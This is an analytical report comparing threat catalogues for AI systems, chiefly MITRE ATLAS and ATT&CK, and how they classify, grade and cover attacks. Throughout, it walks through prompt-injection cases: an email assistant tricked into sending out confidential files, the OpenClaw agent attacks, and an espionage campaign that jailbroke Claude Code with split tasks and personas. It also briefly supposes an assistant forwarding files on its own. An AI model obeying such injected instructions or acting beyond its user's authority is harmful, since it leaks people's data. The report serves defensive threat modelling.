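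The list makes it fairly obvious that Proofpoint can't stop anyone from training a model at home but can stop giving out the scores. The list also lets readers compare the attack with others. A group at Berkeley copied the behaviour of Google Translate and similar services by querying them, then used the copy to find inputs that made two of the real services produce vulgar or wrong translations. Although a spam filter and a translation service are very different products, both attacks depend on training a copy. MITRE links that technique to limiting the number of queries, a defence that might have slowed down the Berkeley group.

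The case study format leaves out much of what an analyst needs to estimate likelihood. It has no field for how many attempts failed, how long the attack took or how many similar targets resisted it. A case study therefore shows that an attack is possible but gives very little evidence of how often it succeeds.

### The stranger's message in six steps

The same format works for the stranger's attempt to get the merger files out of the email assistant.

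| | What happens | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The stranger writes the hidden instruction and tries it on his own copy of the assistant | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting |
| 2 | He emails it to the employee in a message about an invoice | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| 3 | She asks for a summary of her mail, and the model follows the instruction | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
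| 4 | The program runs the file search with her permissions | Privilege Escalation | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| 5 | The files about the merger come back into the prompt | Collection | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools |
| 6 | The program sends them to the stranger | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

In STRIDE this attack is labelled elevation of privilege, which describes only step 4, so the six steps offer more places to intervene. MITRE links both defences missing from the prompt-injection entry to steps 4 and 6. It also recommends that an agent never have permissions its user lacks, the remedy Kohnfelder and Garg gave in 1999. That remedy doesn't help if the employee is allowed to read the merger files herself. Restricting the tools or requiring her approval would stop the attack even if the model always obeyed the stranger.

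Some of these tags are a matter of judgement. Step 2 could be tagged as Phishing, which would link it to ATT&CK, but phishing works by deceiving a person, and the employee need not believe anything the stranger writes. Steps 4 and 5 describe the same search, so another analyst might reasonably combine them and count five steps, or keep them separate, add the harm to the company and count seven. The number of steps in a case study therefore doesn't measure how difficult the attack was.

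The self-copying message from the fault tree has its own entry, LLM Prompt Self-Replication, graded Demonstrated. MITRE files it under Persistence, but its most worrying feature is that it spreads from one firm to the next. Lateral Movement doesn't cover that well either, because MITRE defines that tactic as movement within the victim's own environment.

In the red-teaming advice it added to ATLAS in July 2026, MITRE treats the catalogue as a source of ideas for the question "What can go wrong?" The team first documents what the system is for and draws its own diagram of the components, trust boundaries, data flows and human decision points. It then develops a threat model, using ATLAS to find relevant attacks and put together attack routes. It ranks these by likelihood and severity, neither of which is a field in an ATLAS technique. After the exercise, the team records the gaps it found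 in its threat model.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI's help

In each case so far, the attacker had to defeat an AI system. Attackers can also use AI as a tool against a target that may have no AI. ATT&CK is the usual catalogue for those attacks, because they use ordinary techniques against ordinary networks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released on 13 October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks. It also has entries for 178 groups of attackers and 57 of their campaigns, so defenders can look up which techniques a particular group tends to use.

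Classifying the techniques in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 requires both ATT&CK and ATLAS. ATT&CK's entry on the campaign, reproduced by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes operations at about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators used agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. To get past the model's guardrails, they divided the attacks into separate tasks, wrote special prompts and invented personas. These methods fall under LLM Jailbreak in ATLAS, whose description lists similar ones, including posing as a security researcher and asking for the pieces of something without revealing its purpose. The agents' later actions inside the victims' networks belong in ATT&CK.

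The two halves of the chain concern different defenders. Anthropic could act on the jailbreak, but most of the 30 organisations had no say in how Claude responded to prompts. They could only make their networks harder to break into, as they would against a human intruder. A defender can usually choose the right catalogue by asking what the attacker had to get past, using ATLAS for a model's behaviour and ATT&CK for passwords, servers and software flaws.

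The rule has exceptions in both directions. ATLAS includes Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, in which criminals use AI to clone an executive's voice or face and trick an employee into transferring money, although the target is a person rather than an AI system. The October version of ATT&CK added both "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques, as MITRE describes them, and a campaign in which intruders used AI to break into Mexican government systems. The overlap between the catalogues is likely to grow. A team protecting something like the email assistant should check both, because someone who steals the employee's password can read her mail without trying to fool the model.

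AI also makes it harder to judge an attacker from a list of techniques. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) spent a year studying how attackers use AI and matched the attacks to ATT&CK. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, published at Anthropic, they argue that the results challenge the assumption that technical sophistication, or the range of techniques used, indicates how dangerous an attacker is. A likely reason is that a model can supply techniques to people who could not have carried them out alone, so a long list of techniques may no longer suggest an experienced team.

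### Five other kinds of catalogue

ATLAS is one of several catalogues that a team might consult, and people sometimes treat them as interchangeable. The table compares what an entry in each catalogue represents, how entries get added, and what people use the catalogue for.

| Catalogue | One entry is | What gets in | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | A technique that an attacker uses | Techniques with evidence, at least from research | Planning defences and practice attacks |
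| NIST's taxonomy | A class of attack | Attacks that NIST finds in research or learns of from experts | Common terms for standards and guidance |
| OWASP's lists | A type of risk in an application | What contributors judge to be among the ten most important | Setting priorities for developers |
| Vulnerability databases | A flaw in a particular product | Flaws that someone reports and an authorised body accepts | Finding and fixing affected software |
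| Incident databases | An event in which AI did harm or nearly did | Events with a public report | Learning from past cases |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk that some document describes | Risks taken from published lists and frameworks | Surveying the field and checking for omissions |

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST has published its taxonomy in several editions under the name AI 100-2. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft of the successor, Special Publication 2400-102, and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), keeps the established arrangement, classifying attacks by the type of machine learning involved, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

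The taxonomy classifies the stranger's message as an attack, after deployment, on a generative model that acts as an agent. The attacker controls something the model reads, knows little about the system's internals and wants confidential information. Together, these details place the attack in one category of the hierarchy, indirect prompt injection. The classification doesn't include the order of the steps or imply that anyone has carried out the attack. The taxonomy is more useful to someone who is writing a contract or a standard and wants "poisoning" or "evasion" to mean the same thing to every reader.

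The draft concentrates on agents, whereas the 2025 edition dealt mainly with predictive and generative AI (HSToday, *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*). The draft adds a separate index of attacks on agents. NIST (2026) says in its announcement that the indexes allow "fine-grain referencing", so people will be able to cite a particular attack, much as they do with ATLAS's identifiers.

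The draft also confusingly uses the term "SI systems", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". The matching sentence of the 2025 abstract has "AI systems", and the draft's keywords include "chatbot", so the new term evidently covers the same ordinary systems as the old one, including the email assistant. Nothing in its description suggests that the draft is about superintelligence in the usual sense. Anyone searching both editions will need both terms, at least until NIST settles the final wording.

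### OWASP's ranked lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. It has made a similar list for applications that use language models. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection comes first and "unbounded consumption", the uncontrolled use of computing resources, comes tenth. A separate list covers agents.

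OWASP writes for developers, and some of its entries describe developers' mistakes rather than attackers' methods. For example, "excessive agency" means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. In the email assistant example, the stranger's message is a prompt injection, and the assistant's freedom to send any file to any address is excessive agency. "Excessive agency" may be the more useful label for the developer, because she can't control what strangers write.

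A new entry can be added to a list of ten only by removing an old one or merging it into the new one. Contributors decide what matters most at the time, so a risk that is still just as dangerous can drop off the list because something else seems more pressing. The list is a good starting point for a small team, but it is a poor basis for claiming that an application is secure.

The catalogues borrow from each other. For example, on 31 July 2026 MITRE added a mitigation to ATLAS, drawn from OWASP's tenth entry, that limits how much computing an AI task can use.

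### Databases of vulnerabilities and incidents

The attack on Proofpoint's filter also has an entry in a vulnerability database, numbered CVE-2019-20634. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a system of identifiers for publicly known flaws, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details to each one. ATLAS uses the attack as an example of techniques that might work on many products. The CVE entry concerns one company's filter, and customers can use it to check whether they are affected.

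Vulnerability databases work best when a vendor can release a corrected version. Prompt injection fits them poorly because no update removes it. A database could still record that a certain version of the email assistant sends files without asking, since the developer can correct that. The Proofpoint entry shows some flexibility in what databases accept. Researchers learned from the scores that the filter revealed, though the filter had no coding error of the usual sort.

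Incident databases, by contrast, start with harm that has already happened. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, whether or not anyone attacked it. If the email assistant misread "please don't forward this" and forwarded the message, the event could go into an incident database, but ATLAS would have no technique for it because there was no attacker.

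The evidence behind an incident is often a news report. MITRE's entry on deepfake phishing cites ten records from the AI Incident Database, whose titles are full of words such as "reported", "purportedly" and "alleged". In one, the engineering firm Arup reportedly lost $25 million after criminals imitated its finance chief. These records are among the few places where an analyst can look for how often something happens and what it costs, but they reflect what journalists heard about and chose to cover. They also tend to be stronger on the loss than on the method, while ATLAS case studies are stronger on the method. The two kinds of record do not always agree. In the July file, MITRE still grades deepfake phishing as only Feasible, although the same entry cites frauds that apparently succeeded.

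### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the AI Risk Repository from existing lists of risks. The first version, from 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents. The researchers sorted them by subject, such as misinformation or privacy, and by cause. The causal labels show whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether it does so intentionally, and whether this happens before or after deployment.

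Those labels let the repository include risks that ATLAS, which focuses on attackers, is not designed to hold. One is the version of the email assistant that decides by itself to forward files. An analyst would label the cause as the AI and the timing as after deployment, and would use her own judgement to label the intent. The repository also covers gradual and social harms, such as people losing their autonomy, that nobody could describe as a technique.

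Because the repository is so broad, an entry is evidence only that someone has written about a risk. A leak that has happened many times and a catastrophe that may never happen get the same kind of entry, and neither entry includes steps that a defender could interrupt. An analyst can use the repository to check whether her threat model omits a whole category of harm, but she has to build the scenario for any missing category herself.

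## How new techniques enter a catalogue

The MIT repository includes any risk that appears in a document the researchers used. The people who run catalogues of techniques want more evidence, but they disagree about how much. MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only if a real attacker has used it. It accepts less evidence for ATLAS. PR3TACK, a catalogue that appeared in July 2026, lists only attacks nobody has seen.

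### One technique from research to release

The stranger's attack on the email assistant ends when the program sends him the merger files. MITRE calls that step Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. The entry came from its work with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. Zenity studies how people can misuse agents and presents the results at conferences such as Black Hat. It also maintains the AI Agents Attack Matrix, an open-source list of techniques drawn from its own research and other published work. In 2025, Zenity and MITRE adapted part of this list for ATLAS.

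Other contributors can propose techniques, defences and case studies to MITRE through the ATLAS website. According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), the site checks each uploaded case study against a *schema*, a formal description of what the file must contain. The check can catch a missing field but not an invented attack, so somebody still has to judge the evidence.

According to MITRE's *Contribute*, anyone who proposes a technique for ATT&CK should describe it, supply references showing that real attackers have used it, name the closest existing entries and explain how the new one differs. Many proposals end up as improvements to an existing entry. MITRE receives so many proposals that it can't promise to answer them all.

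Whether something is a new technique or a variant of an old one is partly a matter of convenience. In Zenity's description, the attacker makes an agent use any tool that can write or send something, and puts the stolen data into the tool's output. The agent might send an email, change a document, update a customer's record or generate an image. MITRE could have given each of these its own entry but grouped them together, which suits a defender who would respond to all of them in the same way, by restricting the tool or requiring approval.

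MITRE did divide another of Zenity's techniques, AI Agent Context Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the material an agent works from. One sub-technique covers instructions planted in a chat thread, which last as long as the thread, and the other covers instructions planted in the agent's memory, which carry over to later sessions. The division is useful because a defender has to remove the instructions from different places.

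In September 2025, MITRE released version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data, with 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, including the 14 that Zenity lists as its joint work with MITRE. In the same release, MITRE renamed an older entry, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation.

Zenity's announcement of the new entries ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of its product. A company that helps write a catalogue of attacks can then sell protection against them. This commercial interest is more likely to bias which attacks are listed than how accurately they are described, since the descriptions are public and competitors can test them. A company that protects agents looks for attacks on agents, so weaknesses in other kinds of AI may go unreported for longer, until someone has a reason to report them.

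### The three grades of evidence

Version 5.0.0 also introduced the maturity grades. The examples below come from the July 2026 file.

| Grade | What MITRE requires | An entry with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting | Journals and Conference Proceedings: the attacker reads published papers for details of a company's AI |
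| Demonstrated | Someone has shown that it works in a practice attack or demonstration on a realistic system | Pre-Print Repositories: the attacker reads papers that have not yet been through peer review |
| Realized | A real attacker has used it in an incident | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: the attacker collects public models, data or settings to plan an attack |

The first two grades admit techniques that have not been seen in a real incident. MITRE would reject both from ATT&CK, which excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs and methods seen only in practice attacks. People often miss this difference. For example, Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* describes the catalogue as based on real attacks and realistic demonstrations, which leaves out the Feasible entries.

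A grade reflects the evidence that MITRE has collected, not how likely attackers are to use the technique. For example, MITRE grades the use of journals lower than the use of unreviewed papers, although attackers surely read both. This is probably because it has a demonstration on file only for unreviewed papers. A technique graded Feasible may therefore be in daily use. A grade can also be out of date, as the one for deepfake phishing appears to be.

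The lower grades are still valuable to the developers of the email assistant. If MITRE had applied ATT&CK's rule to ATLAS, it would have had to leave out indirect prompt injection, the central step of the stranger's attack.

### Growth since 2020

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix (ML stands for machine learning). MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, taking most of the tactics and some of the techniques from ATT&CK.

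| Version | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 101 | – | – |

The first two rows come from MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) and *October 2021* (2021), and the third from MITRE's notes on version 5.0.0. The last row comes from AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), whose count is based on MITRE's data file and apparently excludes sub-techniques. The July 2026 file is newer but has no totals at the top.

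Other published totals may be out of date. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, released in November 2025, and cites MITRE's changelog. Another guide, *MITRE ATLAS*, gives the same totals for version 5.4.0, released in February 2026, although Vectra AI says that version added material. The second guide probably repeated an old count under a new version number.

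If AICSR's figure is comparable with MITRE's, the catalogue gained 36 techniques in the four years to September 2025 and another 35 in the next eight months. Attacks on AI didn't necessarily multiply at the same rate. The number of techniques depends heavily on how finely MITRE divides them and how many people are looking for them, and new case studies don't always add to it. Between June and October 2021, MITRE added two case studies, one on backdoors in the models inside mobile apps and one on fooling antivirus software, and needed no new techniques to describe them.

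Many more people now look for techniques to add to ATLAS. In 2024 MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up the Secure AI project, through which its member organisations work on the catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations and report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 defences and 20 case studies. The members include companies that sell security products, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, and others that mainly buy them, such as several banks and the hospital company HCA Healthcare, so the group has a better mix of interests than a single vendor does.

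Most of the members are still large organisations. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Individual Contributors* says the Center has no individual membership, though it encourages individuals to join its research projects. An attack that mostly affects private users or small firms may therefore take longer to reach the catalogue.

MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, whereas it updates ATT&CK roughly every six months. A monthly schedule suits a field where products change quickly, but it gives contributors less time to find out whether a new attack is a lasting method or a fault in one product. That problem came up in MITRE's first report under a new procedure for responding quickly to AI incidents.

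### The OpenClaw report

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act across a user's applications and files without constant supervision. In a report dated 9 February, MITRE (2026) describes four attacks on it, all from the previous sixteen days:

1. On 25 January a security researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. The researcher got credentials for connected applications from the agent's configuration file. Typing requests into the chat was then enough to gain full control of the isolated environment in which the agent ran.
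2. On 26 January researchers showed that a "skill", an add-on that users download from a public registry, could contain a hidden prompt that made the agent run hostile code. They also exploited software flaws to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
3. On 1 February a researcher described a web link that could take over the user's computer after one click. It worked by changing the agent's settings, and an attacker could use it to turn off the requirement that the user confirm actions.
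4. On 3 February the security company HiddenLayer published an attack in which a web page contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them and ran a script, which planted lasting instructions in its future prompts. The attacker could then send it new orders from a remote server.

Within a week of the last attack, MITRE had divided each attack into steps, given it a permanent case-study number and published a table of techniques with their grades and the defences against them. A company running OpenClaw could act on the table at once, for instance by requiring approval before the agent deletes files.

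The conclusions are less secure because researchers carried out all four attacks. MITRE nevertheless writes of finding the techniques that "adversaries rely on", and Sundar (2026) repeats the claim in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. Four published demonstrations are evidence of what researchers tried and found worth publishing. Criminals may prefer more routine methods, such as looking for exposed control panels without attacking the model.

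MITRE also proposes to use maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". This is reasonable only as a rough first sort. A technique that attackers have used once is at least possible outside a laboratory, but its maturity grade does not show how often attackers use it. An analyst who put the grades into a calculation like SaferAI's would be treating the amount of evidence as a frequency.

It is also unclear which techniques were new. MITRE reports "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw" but adds that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. Both statements can't be literally true of the same seven, and the table does not mark which seven they are. At least five of the techniques in the table had been in ATLAS since September 2025, including the one the stranger used to get the merger files out. A method that works against only one product is closer to a vulnerability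 than a technique, and the one-click attack has its own CVE number.

Names can also change quickly. The OpenClaw table includes Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application, and the July file lists what appears to be the same technique as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application. A team that had copied the name but not the identifier would have trouble matching the two entries.

### Should a catalogue include attacks nobody has seen?

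Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, argue that existing catalogues, including ATLAS and OWASP's lists, are too narrow in how they treat agents, harmful content and the stages of an AI system's life. They propose a framework of 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, intended to anticipate new risks as well as measure existing ones.

Their comparison deserves some scepticism. They give Cisco's framework a "yes" on all seven points and ATLAS a "yes" on one. They give ATLAS a "no" for multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had added a group of entries on agents and the misuse of their tools three months earlier. ATLAS may well have been weak on agents that work together, but a flat "no" implies that it didn't cover tools either.

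A broader complaint about catalogues of past attacks is that defenders learn about a technique only after it has harmed someone. The Feasible grade in ATLAS partly addresses this by accepting techniques that have worked only in research. But someone must still have made the attack work, so a danger that follows from a system's design can't be added until a researcher has the time and access to demonstrate it.

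PR3TACK goes further. According to Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them*, Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian built it to list plausible techniques that nobody has observed in real attacks. Contributors describe the technique, assess whether it is feasible, estimate its impact and suggest defences. They may include working code but don't have to. The same idea would fare very differently in the three catalogues:

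| Evidence for the technique | ATT&CK | ATLAS | PR3TACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical argument that it should work | Rejected | No grade for it | Medium priority |
| Academic research | Rejected | Feasible, if the research shows that it works | Low priority, or high with working code |
| A successful practice attack on a realistic system | Rejected | Demonstrated | High priority, with working code |
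| Use by a real attacker | Accepted | Realized | Outside its scope |

PR3TACK's tiers are a little odd because an idea from academic research ranks below one supported only by a technical argument, and because the word "priority" suggests urgency when the tiers mostly grade evidence. PR3TACK's supporters point to harmful attacks that were missing from ATT&CK, such as a ransomware group's practice of shutting down all of a victim's virtual machines. These examples show that a catalogue can miss attacks that have already happened, but they aren't evidence that anyone can predict new ones.

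PR3TACK's most useful contribution may be its categories, because they prompt questions that a record of break-ins might not. One of its 17 tactics, Cognitive Manipulation, covers attempts to wear down the judgement of the people who watch for attacks, for example by getting them used to false alarms. With the email assistant, a stranger could send messages that trigger dozens of harmless requests for approval, wait until the employee stops reading the requests, and then send a message that triggers a harmful one. An analyst can ask about this attack and test for it before it has happened to anyone.

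The main argument against adding imagined attacks is that there is no limit to how many could be added. ATT&CK already has about 700 techniques and sub-techniques for company networks, all of them used by real attackers. A small security team can't defend against all of those, and time spent on imagined attacks leaves less for real ones. MITRE says it favours additions to ATT&CK that cover common behaviour, which is sensible for a catalogue that people use to plan daily work.

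Labels reduce clutter for readers. The ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, so a team with little time can hide everything below Realized. But the catalogue's maintainers still have to keep checking whether someone has used each technique. Unobserved techniques also need a rule for removal. An attack is no longer eligible for PR3TACK once it happens, but one that never happens could stay on the list forever, because no event would show that including it was a mistake.

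Attackers can read the catalogues too. This matters little for most ATLAS entries, because the research is already public and ATLAS lists reading published research as a technique. But a PR3TACK contributor might publish an idea that no attacker has had, and including working code would save attackers further effort. MITRE's plans pose a similar but smaller risk. Cunningham and Dotter write that Secure AI has developed code for imitating attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots, and that MITRE intends to release it. Defenders need such code to practise, but novice attackers could also use it.

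Whether to publish a technique depends largely on whether defenders can act on the warning. One PR3TACK entry describes a harmless-looking device, such as a keyboard, whose built-in software delivers an attack once someone plugs it in. The entry gives defences that a company can adopt now, including a list of approved suppliers. In the OpenClaw table, MITRE marked the defences for three techniques as "Still Under Investigation". Publishing those techniques was defensible because the attacks were already public. Otherwise, it would have been better to tell OpenClaw's developers first and publish after a fix.

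MITRE's compromise for ATLAS seems right for a catalogue that many companies rely on. Someone has to show that a technique works, and readers can see how strong the evidence is. More speculative ideas are still worth collecting in a separate list, where threat modellers can look for inspiration and nobody will mistake them for established attacks.

PR3TACK could also provide evidence about foresight, which the argument lacks. It is at version 0.1, so it has no track record yet. In a few years, researchers could check how many of its techniques real attackers had used and how many new attacks it had missed. They would have to judge matches strictly, because an entry as broad as setting up a trusted supplier account to gain a foothold will eventually match some real attack.

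### The split of Defense Evasion

Adding entries to a catalogue is easier than changing its categories. Until April 2026, ATT&CK had a tactic called Defense Evasion, which covered both hiding from a company's defences and damaging them. On 28 April MITRE split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment. SCYTHE, a security vendor, thinks the old category made it harder for defenders to set priorities, and the email assistant shows why. A stranger who writes instructions in white text on a white background is hiding, but if he gets the assistant to turn off its approval step, he is disabling a defence. A team that was good at finding hidden text could have looked well prepared for Defense Evasion even if it had no alarm for changed settings.

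Replacing the old category creates work because people have built so much on it. Security teams write detection rules, which raise an alarm when software sees a suspicious pattern, and label each rule with a tactic. SCYTHE warns that every rule, report and chart with the old label now has to point to one of the two new tactics. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how customers can find and relabel the rules they wrote themselves, because its software no longer offers the old categories. This work changes only the labels. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* notes that "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28." These companies have products to sell and some reason to exaggerate the importance of the change, but the relabelling still has to be done.

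Splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment also makes reports harder to compare over time. Suppose a firm had 60 rules for Defense Evasion in March, and in May has 50 for Stealth and 10 for Defense Impairment. Its protection is the same, but a manager who compares the two reports may think that ten rules have disappeared. This confusion is more likely because, according to SCYTHE, Stealth kept Defense Evasion's old number, TA0005, so the same code covers more in old documents than in new ones.

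The problem carries over to ATLAS, whose Defense Evasion tactic still links to ATT&CK's TA0005 in the July file. The OpenClaw table puts Modify AI Agent Configuration under Defense Evasion because an attacker can use it to disable an agent's security features. ATT&CK now calls this Defense Impairment, but the link from the ATLAS tactic leads to Stealth.

MITRE does a lot to make such changes easier to follow. It explained the reasons for the split in March and published transition guidance and a machine-readable list of changes. It also distinguishes *revoked* entries, which another entry replaces, from *deprecated* ones, which it retires without a replacement. In April, for example, it revoked two techniques in the catalogue for industrial control systems, Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials, and made them sub-techniques of a new entry, Insecure Credentials, so anyone with an old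 label can find its successor. MITRE can also restore retired entries, as it did in October with a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared nine versions earlier.

The work that such changes require is another reason to keep speculative attacks in a separate list. Categories for attacks that nobody has seen are the most likely to need revising once the attacks begin. Revising PR3TACK's 17 tactics takes almost no work while few people depend on them, but changing ATT&CK creates work for security teams around the world.

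## How complete a catalogue is, and what coverage measures

*Coverage* is the share of a stated list that a defence, a method or another list addresses. Most misunderstandings of it come from the denominator, which is the list itself. A security team that "covers 90% of ATT&CK" addresses 90% of the techniques in that catalogue, which doesn't mean it would catch nine attacks in ten, as a manager who hears the figure will probably assume.

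### The denominator

A firm's coverage can fall when the catalogue grows, even if its defences stay the same. According to MITRE, ATT&CK had 222 techniques for company networks in April 2026, so a firm that could detect 200 of them had 90% coverage. In October MITRE added more techniques, including some involving AI. If the total rose by five, the same firm's coverage would fall to 88%.

The choice of unit matters much more. The April version also had 475 sub-techniques, which makes 697 entries in all. If the firm has 200 rules and each detects a single entry, its coverage is 29%. The firm reaches 90% only by counting a technique as covered whenever it can detect some part of that technique.

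Neither number is a share of attacks. Suppose a list has 20 techniques for attacking the email assistant, and the firm can block 18 of them. In one year it faces 100 attacks. Seventy use one of the two techniques it can't block, hidden instructions and stolen passwords, because both are easy and effective. Another ten use methods that aren't on the list, and the firm blocks the remaining 20. Its coverage is 90%, but it stops 20 of the 100 attacks. A rival that could block only hidden instructions and stolen passwords would have 10% coverage and would stop 70.

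Low coverage can also be enough. The stranger's theft of the merger files takes six steps, and the firm can prevent it by reliably blocking any one of them. This defence works until an attacker finds a route that avoids the blocked step.

### One procedure is not a technique

Security teams often present coverage as a *heatmap*, a chart of the whole catalogue in which they colour each technique that some rule addresses. But a rule may detect only one procedure, and a technique can have many. MITRE supplied 1,758 *analytics*, descriptions of suspicious activity for a rule to look for, with the April version of ATT&CK. That is about two and a half for each technique and sub-technique.

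In the last step of the stranger's attack, the assistant sends him the files. If the firm had an alarm for outgoing mail with an attachment, the stranger could have the assistant paste the text into a shared document instead, which ATLAS puts under the same technique. He may not even need to inject a prompt, because MITRE includes cases in which the tool itself is malicious, and elsewhere cites an add-on for AI agents that stole users' email. The alarm would detect neither method, yet the heatmap would have a coloured square for the entire technique.

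*Blog Posts*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), describes a case study of 144 detection rules for Windows security logs. It concludes that labelling rules with ATT&CK techniques doesn't show how deep or how good the detection is. CTID proposes also measuring "implementation coverage" and detection quality. This should make it harder for a firm to claim that it covers a whole technique when it has only one alarm for it, though it takes much more work than marking techniques on a chart.

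### Searching for missing entries

Researchers can use the same fraction to measure a catalogue. They draw up or borrow a list of attacks and count how many the catalogue contains.

In June 2025, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu compared ATLAS with their own list of attacks on AI in *Securing AI Systems*, which they wrote for Japan's AI Safety Institute. They identified eleven major types of attack and divided one of them into six, making 16 in all. Five of the 16 had no counterpart in ATLAS, so it covered 69% of their list.

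Kiribuchi and colleagues deliberately kept their list short. They wrote it as a guide for people without specialist knowledge, and say that a survey of the latest attacks was beyond its scope. They also note that NIST's 2025 taxonomy has three separate identifiers for model poisoning, so a longer list doesn't necessarily contain more attacks.

The July 2026 ATLAS file has something close to most of the five missing attacks:

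| Attack missing in June 2025 | What the attacker does | Nearest match in the July 2026 file | Gap filled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Works out a private detail about someone in the training data | Invert AI Model, which mentions reconstructing sensitive features | Largely |
| Property inference | Learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a disease | Infer Training Data Membership, which includes "global characteristics" of the data | Yes, under another name |
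| Prompt stealing | Works out someone's prompt from the model's output | Extract LLM System Prompt, which describes injection and reading a configuration file | Not clearly |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further to remove its safeguards | LLM Jailbreak, which includes fine-tuning a model to refuse less | Yes |
| Rowhammer | Flips bits in a memory chip by accessing neighbouring cells over and over | Poison AI Model, which includes changing a model's weights directly | Only in general terms |

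Some of these may never have been real gaps. MITRE created the entry on training data membership in 2021 and last revised it in May 2026, so Kiribuchi and colleagues may have overlooked the words "global characteristics", or MITRE may have added them later. An entry that matches an attack only in general terms can also be of little use. A defender who reads about poisoned models will think of checking where a model came from, but Rowhammer is a fault in the memory hardware and needs a different remedy.

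Even well-known research can take years to get its own entry. In March 2026 MITRE added a sub-technique to ATLAS for queries designed to use as much computing power as possible. One paper it cites, from 2020, describes "sponge examples" that do this to vision and language models. ATLAS already covered the idea in a broader entry on running up a victim's costs, but readers had to know to look there.

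In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) searched more widely. They collected 93 threats: 26 from real-world incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed literature. They also examined 854 software repositories. They used a group of AI agents to process more than 300 articles and extract attack methods, vulnerabilities and the stages of an AI system's life that each attack affects.

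Foundjem and colleagues took 26 of their 93 threats, or 28%, from ATLAS. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the threats are in ATLAS, because a threat they took from a paper could be there as well. They were also counting incidents in ATLAS, and an incident may involve several techniques.

Foundjem and colleagues name threats they consider outside ATLAS's coverage. One is stealing a commercial language model by querying it, although ATLAS has had an entry on extracting models through queries since 2021. Another is a model leaking training data it has memorised. MITRE's entry on data leakage dates from 2023, and in the July file it includes training data.

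Foundjem and colleagues' better candidate is "preference-guided" optimisation. The attacker has the model compare versions of an attack, uses its judgements to improve them, and repeats this until one works. They report that larger and better-calibrated models can be more vulnerable, because their comparisons help the attacker more. The July file covers automated searches for jailbreak prompts in general, so whether the new method is a missing technique or one more procedure depends on how finely MITRE wants to divide the list.

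The gaps found through the repositories were of a different kind. The most frequent flaws were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, in widely used software such as TensorFlow. These are serious, but they are ordinary software flaws that belong in a vulnerability database. The study's results also need checking by hand, because its introduction wrongly gives GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional neural network.

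### A list of 193 threats from groups of agents

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, studied systems in which several agents share memory and hand each other tasks. They wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and used a generative AI model to identify about 1,700 possible threats from it. A certified specialist reviewed these, and the final list has 193 main threats in nine categories. Nguyen and colleagues then scored 16 security frameworks against all 193. The best, from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, scored 65.3%, and five of the threats appeared in none of the 16.

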